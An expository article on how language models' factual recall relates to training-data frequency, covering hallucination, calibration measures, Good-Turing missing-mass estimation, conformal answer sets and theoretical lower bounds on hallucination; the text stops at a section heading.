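# Can a language model tell where its knowledge ends from how often it saw things in training?

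## What it means for a model to know the limits of its knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large collection of text, to predict how a text continues. It also learns facts from that text, so it can answer many questions from memory. It recalls facts that appear often in the training text better than facts that appear once or twice. When it cannot recall a fact, it often gives a plausible false answer, called a hallucination, in the same tone as a true one. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from memory and those it cannot.

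*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of Albert Einstein's birthday, which large models seldom get wrong, and the birthday of a person whom the training text mentions only once, in an obituary. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

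### From text to facts

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Developers then train the resulting base model on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to make it a useful assistant.

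The model answers a question by producing one token after another from these probabilities. After the words "Albert Einstein was born on", almost all the probability should fall on 14 March. A base model that has retained nothing about the person in the obituary will still tend to produce a date, because dates usually follow such words in ordinary text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

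Researchers often write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Einstein, date of birth, 14 March 1879). This makes facts countable, though it simplifies real articles, whose sentences often relate two entities in more complicated ways. The frequency of a fact is the number of times the training data states it. Researchers usually approximate this by counting the texts that mention both the subject and the object. When a developer keeps the training data secret, they use popularity instead, for instance the page views of a Wikipedia article.

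A few facts appear very often in training data, but most belong to the long tail of facts that each appear only a handful of times. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that tests built on well-known facts can hide how badly models do in the tail. A typical tail question is which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

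### Frequency, recall, confidence and words

In everyday talk about what a model "knows," people conflate how often a fact appeared in the training data, whether the model can recall it, how confident the model is in its answer, and what it tells the user.

How often a fact appeared in training does not alone determine whether a model can recall it, because recall also depends on the model and the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly name the club when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the club, even though the fact's frequency is the same in both cases. Of the paper's Wikipedia facts that GPT-5 had demonstrably stored, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the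 question reversed it.

Confidence is harder to define, because token probabilities apply to wording rather than meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) address this by sampling many answers to one question, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3 seemed to have little confidence in any date for Kalai's birthday, though the evidence is only three samples.

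Yet each of the three replies gave only a date, with no sign of doubt. Yona and colleagues distinguish intrinsic uncertainty, the tendency to give conflicting answers to the same question, from linguistic uncertainty, the doubt a model puts into words. They report that the two match poorly in current models, which mostly sound sure.

It is far from obvious that a model, or someone studying it, can recover how often the training data stated a fact and use this to make the model's statements match what it can recall. The finished model has no separate record of how often each fact appeared in pretraining. Any remaining information about those counts must be in the weights, mixed with everything else the model learned.

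### Kinds of ignorance

A model can fail to answer for several reasons, and frequency bears on them differently.

A model may never have seen a particular fact in training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the obituary that gives someone's birthday is missing from the training data, the model can't work out the date from the rest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which appear often in training text and which models rarely get wrong.

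A model can also fail to learn a fact it saw in training. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored, or "encoded", a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if, out of eight tries, more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, failed this test on 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed on 23%. Training data usually includes Wikipedia, so the small model had probably seen most of the facts it failed to encode.

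A third possibility is that the fact is in the weights but the model does not recall it when asked. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Letting the models reason in writing before they answered cut this to 11–12%. Popularity mostly affected recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding fell only from 99.5% for facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages to 94.5% for the least viewed fifth, whereas recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. So for a large model, a low count may be a better sign that a fact is hard to recall than that it is missing. It is uncertain whether this holds for much rarer facts, because even a little-read Wikipedia page is a much more prominent source than a single obituary.

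Later training can also cut off a model's access to facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65.03% to 43.95% after further training on a specialised subject. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests, MedMCQA and MMLU, held steady or rose slightly. These tests cover different facts, so the contrast alone does not prove that the lost trivia were still in the weights. The pretraining counts had not changed, so a prediction of recall based on them alone would have missed the drop.

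Other facts have changed since training. For these, frequency can be misleading, since the training data will mention a minister who held office for ten years more often than a successor appointed shortly before the data ends. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that Llama 2 tends to answer as if it were 2019, although its training data reaches into 2022.

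Finally, there are questions no model could learn to answer from text. Some have no answer, and others have an answer that no public text records, such as an unlisted birthday.

Li and colleagues sort knowledge by a stricter test, namely whether the probability of the right answer passes a set threshold under different wordings of the question. Knowledge that passes under every wording tried is "prompt-agnostic known". If some wordings succeed and others fail, it is "prompt-sensitive known". Knowledge that humans have and that no wording can draw from the model is "model-specific unknown", and what no human knows is "model-agnostic unknown". From these they build three nested boundaries:

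- The outward boundary encloses what the model gets right under every wording tested.
- The parametric boundary encloses what at least one possible wording could bring out.
- The universal boundary encloses everything humans know and can put as a question and answer.

The Oasis fact lies between the outward and parametric boundaries for a model that fails on it in one direction. The birthday in the obituary lies outside the parametric boundary if the model retained nothing of it. It is hard to establish that a model retained nothing, because nobody can try every wording, and a model that fails a hundred times may still succeed on the next attempt. The taxonomy also puts facts a model never saw in the same class as facts it saw but did not learn, although a count from the training data would distinguish them. An unlisted birthday fits awkwardly too, since the person concerned knows it.

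*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses an earlier definition, which counts a fact as known if the model answers correctly for at least one wording of the question. This is too lenient a standard for honesty towards a user, because the user asks in one wording and isn't helped if only a different one would have produced the right answer.

### Whole classes and single questions

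Kalai and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, if 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear there exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The argument builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the items seen once in a sample to judge how much the sample has missed. The result is useful to a developer who wants to know how unreliable a model will be about birthdays in general, but it tells someone asking about one particular person very little.

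Counts for individual facts would work better because they would rank Einstein's birthday above one given in a single obituary, and a model could use that ranking to decide which question to answer. But the birthdays of two people with one obituary each would still have the same count, even if the model remembered only one of them.

The standard measures of confidence reflect the same difference. A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with the actual rate of being right: as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin *B* a weight in proportion to the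 answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016). A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives a formal definition that counts ties as one half, which matters in the example below.

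Suppose a model gives ten birthdays, six right and four wrong, and three methods each assign a confidence to every answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) here uses ten equal bins.

| Method | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 for all | 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two levels | 0.8 for four, 0.4 for two | 0.8 for one, 0.4 for three | 0 | 0.71 |
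| Inflated | 0.99 for all | 0.95 for all | 0.37 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated because the model is right 60% of the time, but it can't distinguish Einstein from the obituary because it gives every question the estimate for the whole class. The two-level score is also perfectly calibrated, since four of the five answers at 0.8 are right, as are two of the five at 0.4. Of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 12, ties in 10 and scores lower in two. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 17/24. The inflated score is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the right answers from the wrong ones without error.

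Good calibration alone is weak evidence that a model can tell where its knowledge ends. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on question answering when they replied in a word or a sentence. They suggest that pretraining should correct simple calibration errors, because a model that was 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time could improve its predictions by shifting some probability away from its top answer. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, and also when models reasoned step by step. These findings don't show how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues collected published results on that ranking and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions.

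The drawback of such a figure becomes clear when a model uses its confidence to decide whether to abstain. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. The simplest rule is to answer only when confidence is above a chosen threshold. With the constant score, the model gives either all ten birthdays or none. With the two-level score and a threshold of 0.5, it gives five, of which one is wrong. The error rate among the answers given falls from 40% to 20%, but the model withholds two birthdays that it had right.

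Yona and colleagues simulated the same tradeoff on a larger scale, using a well-calibrated score whose AUROC was also 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share discarded was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, which no method they knew of reached on questions that depend on stored knowledge. They would rather the model give its uncertain answers and mark them as uncertain. This keeps the right answers, but it too requires confidence that differs from one question to the next. Attaching the same "I may be wrong" to all ten birthdays would be as uninformative as the constant 0.6.

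## Estimating how much a sample has missed

Kalai and colleagues base their lower limit for birthday errors on the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass. If you draw statements of people's birthdays at random from a huge body of text, the missing mass after *n* draws is the probability that the next one is about someone who has not come up yet. Because it is a probability rather than a number of people, a million people whom the text almost never mentions may add up to a small missing mass.

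The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is *N*₁/*n*, where *N*₁ is the number of people who came up exactly once. This fraction is the singleton rate, or the monofact rate when the items are facts. Suppose that in 100 statements 40 people come up once, 10 come up twice and 10 come up four times. The estimate is 40/100, so the next statement has about a 40% chance of being about someone new. Using raw frequencies instead would give a chance of zero, because the 60 people already seen account for all 100 statements.

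### Origin and adjusted counts

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000). Part of each key was a three-letter sequence picked from a book. People tended to open the book at the same places, such as where the binding was creased, so some sequences recurred. Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to have come up before. With his permission, his wartime colleague I. J. Good published the theory in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). Good credits Turing with the central formula and presents it as a way to study samples of animals, though he also mentions vocabulary and chess openings.

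Good wanted the probability of every species, including those in the sample. If a species appears *r* times in *n* draws, then *r*/*n* is a poor estimate when *r* is small, because such frequencies add up to 1 and leave nothing for the species the sample missed. Good replaces *r* with an adjusted count:

$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{N_{r+1}}{N_r}$$

For the people who came up once in the birthday sample, this gives 2 × 10/40 = 0.5. Each gets a probability of 0.5/100, half the raw frequency, and the 40 together get 0.20.

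The formula fails for people mentioned twice. Because nobody was mentioned three times, it gives them an adjusted count of 3 × 0/10 = 0, as if the text would never mention them again. For a count of three, the formula divides by zero. The gap at three is an accident of a small sample, and Good's remedy is to smooth the numbers *N*₁, *N*₂, *N*₃ and so on before using them. He pictures them as piles of pennies and allows small moves between nearby piles. Here, moving five people from a count of four to a count of three would give those seen twice an adjusted count of 3 × 5/10 = 1.5, which is far more sensible.

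Good left the smoothing partly to judgement, and suggested that two or three people do it separately to show how reliable the results are. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) still lists smoothing among the method's practical weaknesses, along with the need to choose a count above which to return to raw frequencies. It proposes a method based on maximum likelihood instead. These problems affect the estimate of the missing mass less, since smoothing often changes *N*₁/*n* very little.

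### Why counting singletons works

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a statement concerns person *i*. All *n* draws miss this person with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, and in that case the person adds *p*ᵢ to the missing mass *M*. The expected missing mass is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n .$$

The same person comes up exactly once with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because the one appearance can fall on any of the *n* draws. Adding this up over everyone and dividing by *n* gives the expected singleton rate:

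$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1} .$$

The two sums differ only by one factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ in each term. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\sum_i p_i^2 (1-p_i)^{n-1} ,$$

which is 1/*n* times the expected total probability of the people seen exactly once. Since no total probability can exceed 1, the estimate is on average too high by at most 1/*n*. In the birthday sample, where the people seen once have a total probability of about 0.20, the bias is only about 0.002.

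Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, describe another way to see this. If we remove one of the 100 statements, we can check whether the other 99 mention the same person. For 40 of the 100 statements they don't, so the removed statement names someone new. The singleton rate is the share of statements for which this happens, and it is an exactly unbiased estimate of the missing mass after *n* − 1 draws.

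### How far off one sample can be

A small average error would be little comfort if single samples varied wildly. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved that the missing mass stays close to its expected value whatever the underlying probabilities are. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, simplified the proof and tightened one side of the result:

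$$\Pr(M > \mathbb{E}[M] + \varepsilon) \le e^{-n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \Pr(M < \mathbb{E}[M] - \varepsilon) \le e^{-1.92\,n\varepsilon^2} .$$

With 10,000 draws, the chance that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than 0.03 is at most about 1 in 8,000.

The singleton rate also varies from sample to sample, so a bound on the estimate's error has to allow for both. Kalai and colleagues use one that follows from McAllester and Ortiz's work. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

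$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}} .$$

At 95% confidence this guarantee comes to about 0.05 for 10,000 draws, but 0.52 for the 100 birthday statements, which is useless for an estimate of 0.40. The usual error is much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that even for the least favourable probabilities the expected squared error is at most 0.618/*n*, so the typical error for 100 draws is at most about 0.08.

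These are limits on absolute error. An error of 0.005 hardly matters when the missing mass is 0.40, but it is five times a missing mass of 0.001. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can guarantee a small percentage error for every possible distribution. In their construction, items come in pairs, and each pair has half the total probability of the pair before it. One item has a quarter of its pair's probability and the other has three quarters. When a sample contains only one item of a pair and nothing from later pairs, an estimator can't tell from the sample whether the absent item is the more probable one. If it is, the missing mass is 7/5 as large as it would otherwise be.

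Given enough data, the Good-Turing estimate has a small percentage error when probabilities fall off slowly, as in a power law. The long tail of facts in training text looks more like this case than the halving one.

### Applying it to training text

Applying the estimate to a corpus requires counting the facts in it, which takes access to the training data because the model contains no table of counts.

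Counting also requires deciding when two sentences state the same fact. Suppose each of the 10 people who came up twice in the birthday sample appears once under a full name and once under a nickname. A program that fails to match the names will count 20 more singletons and raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.60. A program that merges different people called John Smith can count too few singletons and lower the estimate. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the theory to count items as the same if they lie within a chosen distance of each other. This makes the matching rule explicit, but someone still has to choose the distance.

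A more serious problem is that the proof assumes independent draws, but websites copy each other's text. If a second website copied all 100 birthday statements, the sample would have 200 statements and no singletons. The estimated missing mass would fall to zero, even though the sample included no new people. Removing duplicate pages helps with exact copies, but ten news stories that rewrite one press release are harder to spot.

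*Forking* (2026) tests an estimate on real training text. The estimate uses only training counts to predict how often a context, meaning a stretch of text, will have a continuation that never followed it in training. It closely matches how these new continuations become rarer as a context becomes more frequent, but it is too low overall. Copied text would lower the estimate, but other departures from the theory could too.

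Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would apply only to the next statement drawn from the same body of text, and users' questions are not drawn from that text. Users may ask about obscure relatives far more often than the web mentions them, which would make the share of questions about unseen people higher than the missing mass.

The estimate also does not identify the unseen people, because it is a single number for birthdays as a whole. The adjusted count gives the same 0.005 to all 40 people who came up once, so it does not distinguish between them.

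### Sampling a model's own answers

Researchers have avoided several of these problems by applying the same formula to a model's answers instead of its training data. They sample and group answers much as Nakkiran and colleagues did to measure confidence, but then count the groups that contain a single answer. *N*₁/*n* then estimates the probability that the next answer will differ in meaning from all the earlier ones. This method doesn't require access to the corpus, and it gives each question its own estimate. The draws are also independent if every attempt starts afresh with the same settings.

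Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday ten times and gives one date five times, another three times, and two others once each. Because two of the ten answers are dates that appeared only once, the estimated missing mass is 2/10. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the remaining 0.8, called the coverage, to estimate how many distinct answers the model could give. Dividing the four observed dates by 0.8 gives an estimate of five.

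This calculation fails when every answer is different. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so the estimated missing mass is 3/3 and the coverage is zero. Taken literally, this means every future answer would be new, and the estimated number of possible answers is undefined. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) therefore replaces the simple formula with a hybrid estimate, which combines the Good-Turing approach with a measure of how similar the sampled answers are in meaning, and uses the result to detect wrong answers. Its improvements are largest when there are very few samples, where the simple estimate is weakest.

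We still have to decide which answers count as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tracks the singleton rate as more samples are drawn from models. When it groups answers by wording, paraphrases count as different answers and inflate the number of singletons, so it treats those curves as upper limits on how much is new.

A low missing mass shows only that the model repeats its answers, which may be wrong. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten attempts, its estimated missing mass is zero, even though the capital is Canberra.

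### Answer sets that allow for the unseen

One way to connect repeated answers to correctness is to test the model on questions with known answers. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. If a user asks for 90% coverage, the sets should contain the right answer to at least 90% of questions.

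A language model makes this awkward, because the right answer may never appear among the samples. The researchers therefore add a special label, "everything else", which stands for all answers the model has not yet given. A set with this label covers the right answer even if the model never produced it, but it tells the user very little. The aim is to keep the promised coverage while using the label as rarely as possible. Their method, CPQ, works as follows:

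1. It samples answers one at a time and groups them by meaning. After *t* samples, it estimates how much one more would reduce the missing mass as 2*N*₂/*t*², where *N*₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. It stops when this gain falls below a threshold, which the researchers set so that the average number of samples stays within a budget.
2. It gives each answer it has seen a score of 1 minus its estimated probability. The label "everything else" gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass, so it always scores at least as high as any answer actually seen.
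3. On a separate set of questions with known answers, it records the score of each right answer. If the right answer is not among the samples, it records the score of "everything else". For 90% coverage, it then finds the cutoff that at least 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the limited number of questions.
4. For a new question, it returns everything that scores no higher than the cutoff.

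The formula in the first step comes from the same kind of comparison that justifies counting singletons. One more draw lowers the expected missing mass by the sum of *p*²(1 − *p*)ᵗ over all answers, and the expected number of answers seen exactly twice in *t* + 2 draws is (*t* + 2)(*t* + 1)/2 times that sum. The rule needs a minimum number of draws, because otherwise it would stop after one sample, when no answer can have appeared twice. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that both of their estimates can be noisy with very few samples.

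Suppose ten samples produce one answer six times, another twice and two more once each. The estimated missing mass is 0.2, and the four answers share the remaining 0.8 in proportion to their counts. The answers score 0.52, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.92, and "everything else" scores 1.8. The user gets the two most common answers with a cutoff of 0.9, and all four plus "everything else" with a cutoff of 1.85.

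The coverage guarantee requires only that the test questions and the new question be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls at or below the cutoff at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the missing-mass estimate is inaccurate, though a bad estimate would make the sets less useful. The guarantee is an average over questions, so coverage could be 99% for questions about famous people and 60% for questions about obscure ones.

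Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ with two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, on naming shapes from drawing instructions, solving school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and reasoning about dates. They compared CPQ with two earlier conformal methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the "everything else" label to both. The table gives the share of answer sets that included this label, so lower is better.

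| Task | Target coverage | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Shapes | 90% | 77% | 93% | 76% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 74% | 56% | 48% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |
| Dates | 90% | 63% | 92% | 72% |

CPQ's coverage was within one percentage point of the target in all six rows. CLM used the label less often on dates at the 90% target, but it reached only 84% coverage there. CPQ's advantage is large at the easier targets and mostly shrinks at the harder ones. At 90% coverage on shapes and dates, roughly three quarters of CPQ's sets effectively allow any answer.

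Consistent errors help to explain why high coverage so often requires sets that include "everything else". When a model repeats one wrong answer, the estimated missing mass is zero, just as it is when the model repeats a correct one, so the estimate cannot distinguish the two cases. "Everything else" then gets the maximum score of 2. If a model repeats one wrong answer on more than 10% of the test questions, a 90% target raises the cutoff to 2, and every new question gets a set that includes "everything else", even those the model answers correctly. All three tasks also test reasoning rather than recall of rare facts, so it remains unclear how well the method would detect the limits of a model's stored knowledge.

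### Estimating what a model has yet to produce

The singletons in a sample can also help predict how many new items a larger sample would contain. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) applied this idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear only once. Efron and Thisted estimated that he knew at least about 35,000 more, and noted that the data could not set an upper limit.

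In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models with a method called KnowSum. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times to list 50 human diseases. They checked the names against outside sources such as Wikipedia and a disease database, discarded the invalid ones, merged different names for the same item, and counted how often each item appeared. From these counts they estimated how many more valid items would appear in a further sample 100 times as large.

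The simplest formula for the number of new items in a further *tn* draws is

$$tN_1 - t^2N_2 + t^3N_3 - t^4N_4 + \cdots$$

For the birthday sample, it predicts 40 − 10 + 0 − 10 = 20 new people in the next 100 statements. For the next 200, it predicts 80 − 40 + 0 − 160 = −120, which is impossible. Li and colleagues use a version that keeps only the first *k* terms and shrinks the later ones most. This version multiplies the term for items seen *s* times by the probability of at least *s* successes in *k* trials, each with a 1/(*t* + 1) chance of success. With *k* = 6, one of the values they tried, it predicts about 31 new people in the next 200 statements.

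GPT-3.5 listed more valid theorems than GPT-4o (868 to 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 to 1,189). GPT-4o had named more of its theorems only once or twice, which suggests that it had more left to list. Llama 3 70B listed 1,777 diseases out of an estimated total of 7,564. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their knowledge.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. To check their method, the researchers hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extended at most three times beyond the visible sample, while the headline estimates extend 100 times beyond it. The theorems in one list are also not independent draws, because a model writing a list tends to avoid repeating itself.

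Some of the totals are also hard to believe as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated total was 201 theorems, against 1,194 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model. It is more likely that Claude kept listing the same famous theorems than that it knows fewer. KnowSum estimates what a model would eventually produce in response to one prompt, and a model may correctly answer questions about many theorems that it would never list.

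Only the checking step restricts the estimate to true items. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked models to invent jobs they might find appealing, and accepted any fluent reply because none could be false. They then used the same formula to estimate how many more ideas each model might produce. If the formula were applied to unchecked lists of theorems, it would treat an invented theorem that appeared once like a real one, and each such invention would raise the estimate of how many more theorems the model might produce.

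## Why facts seen once set a floor on errors

The singleton rate of a training set estimates how often the next statement from the same source would be about something new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connects this rate to a model's errors. A base model that predicts text well has learned how often text states new facts, so it will make new statements about as often. If nothing in its training shows which new statements are true, nearly all of them will be false. The model will produce falsehoods at about the singleton rate or higher, even if every statement in the training data is true.

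The floor comes from errors about facts the model never saw, and the number of singletons is used only to estimate how many such facts there are. A model with a perfect memory would correctly give the birthday from the single obituary, but it would also make up birthdays for people whose obituaries were not in the sample. Real models also forget some of the facts they saw once, which adds errors above the floor.

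### Arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, and their theorem covers only arbitrary facts. One of their examples of an arbitrary fact is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", so a good predictor has to give sentences like this some probability. But if a model makes up such sentences, almost all of them will be false. The inequality 17 < 124398 is a systematic fact, because a model that has learned the rule can write it correctly without having seen it.

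Kalai and Vempala also simplify the setting. Each document states at most one fact, the documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes, every training statement is true, and the model writes without a prompt. Most of these simplifications make errors easier to avoid, so a floor that holds here should usually hold in messier conditions too. They concede that it might not, because a model could be less likely to hallucinate if, for example, each document contained several facts.

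The theorem relies most on two further assumptions. One is that true claims are sparse, meaning that false but plausible claims far outnumber them. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and the ratio of wrong to right is much higher for lunches, where the food, the place and the reason can all vary.

The other assumption, regularity, is that given the training data, all claims absent from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing in the source. The assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model can learn the habit.

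Birthdays also break the rule slightly, since knowing someone's birthday rules out 364 other dates for that person. Suppose there are 1,000 people and the training text gives the birthdays of 60. Of the 365,000 possible claims, 364,940 are unseen, but the 940 true ones are all among the 343,100 claims about the other 940 people. Kalai and Vempala allow for such cases with a factor *r*, the ratio of the likeliest unseen claim's probability of being true to the average for all unseen claims. Here *r* is 364,940/343,100, or about 1.06, which barely changes the result.

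### Calibration for generated text

Ordinary calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. For a model that writes freely, Kalai and Vempala instead compare how often the model makes a claim with how often the source does. The model is calibrated in this sense if the claims it makes with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in the source.

The theorem requires calibration on claims, which are grouped by meaning so that different wordings of one fact count together. Calibration on single tokens would not be enough. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated on tokens, yet they mostly produce gibberish that asserts nothing.

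Suppose the missing mass is exactly 0.40, as estimated from the earlier sample of 100 birthday statements about 60 people. A crude model could give each of the 60 seen birthdays a probability of 0.01 and divide the remaining 0.40 equally among the 364,940 unseen claims. This model is calibrated, because the seen birthdays have a total probability of 0.60 in the source and the unseen ones 0.40. Calibration doesn't require its probabilities to reflect that some people come up more often than others. Since 364,000 of the unseen claims are false, the model hallucinates 39.9% of the time. Kalai and Vempala use this construction to show that nobody can prove a much higher floor in general.

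A model that only repeated its training statements would never hallucinate, but it would give the unseen claims a total probability of zero, while the source gives them 0.40. Miscalibration in the theorem is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability for each claim and the average source probability of the claims in its group. For the model that only repeats, this distance is at least 0.40, which removes the theorem's floor on errors.

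For regular facts, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{true claims}}{\text{false claims}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The factor of 300 comes from requiring 99% confidence, and it makes this version weak for birthdays. With 364 false claims for each true one, the third term is 0.82, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 0.20. At 90% confidence, the factor drops to 30 and the term to 0.08. For lunches, the term is negligible at either confidence level.

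### Questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may abstain. In their setting each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of possible ones, so the answer to one question reveals nothing about another. The training text sometimes answers a question and sometimes replies "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. The error rate, err, is the share of questions that the model answers wrongly if questions come up as often as they do in training. With a probability of at least 99%,

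$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

where min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether an answer is valid. Half the test items pair a question with a reply from the source, and the other half pair it with a random wrong answer. For birthdays, the classifier accepts a reply if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. The model's error rate turns out to be at least about twice the classifier's, for these reasons:

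1. When the classifier accepts a wrong date, the model itself produces that date with a probability above 1/364. The test presents it with a probability of only half of 1/364, because half the items are wrong answers and there are 364 to choose from. The model therefore makes this error more than twice as often as the classifier.
2. When the classifier rejects valid replies, its errors amount to half the share of source replies that fall below the cutoff. If δ is small, the model's own replies fall below the cutoff about as often as the source's do. Only two of the low-probability replies to a question can be valid, the right date and "I don't know", and together they have a probability of at most 2/364. The rest of the model's low-probability output is wrong.
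3. For a person whose birthday the training text never gave, the classifier does no better than a coin toss. Suppose it accepts 100 of the 365 dates. The right date is among them with probability 100/365, and so is a random wrong date. The classifier then errs on 265/365 of the right dates and 100/365 of the wrong ones, which averages to one half. The result is the same however many dates it accepts.

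The classifier's error rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. Twice that error rate is at least about the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

The quantity δ is the difference between how often the model's replies and the source's replies fall above the cutoff. Pretraining should keep it small, just as it should correct simple errors in ordinary calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the training loss starts to change if all the probabilities above the cutoff grow or shrink by the same factor, so a large δ would mean that this simple rescaling could still lower the loss.

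There is less direct evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on such a test differs from calibration of generated text.

### The floor in numbers

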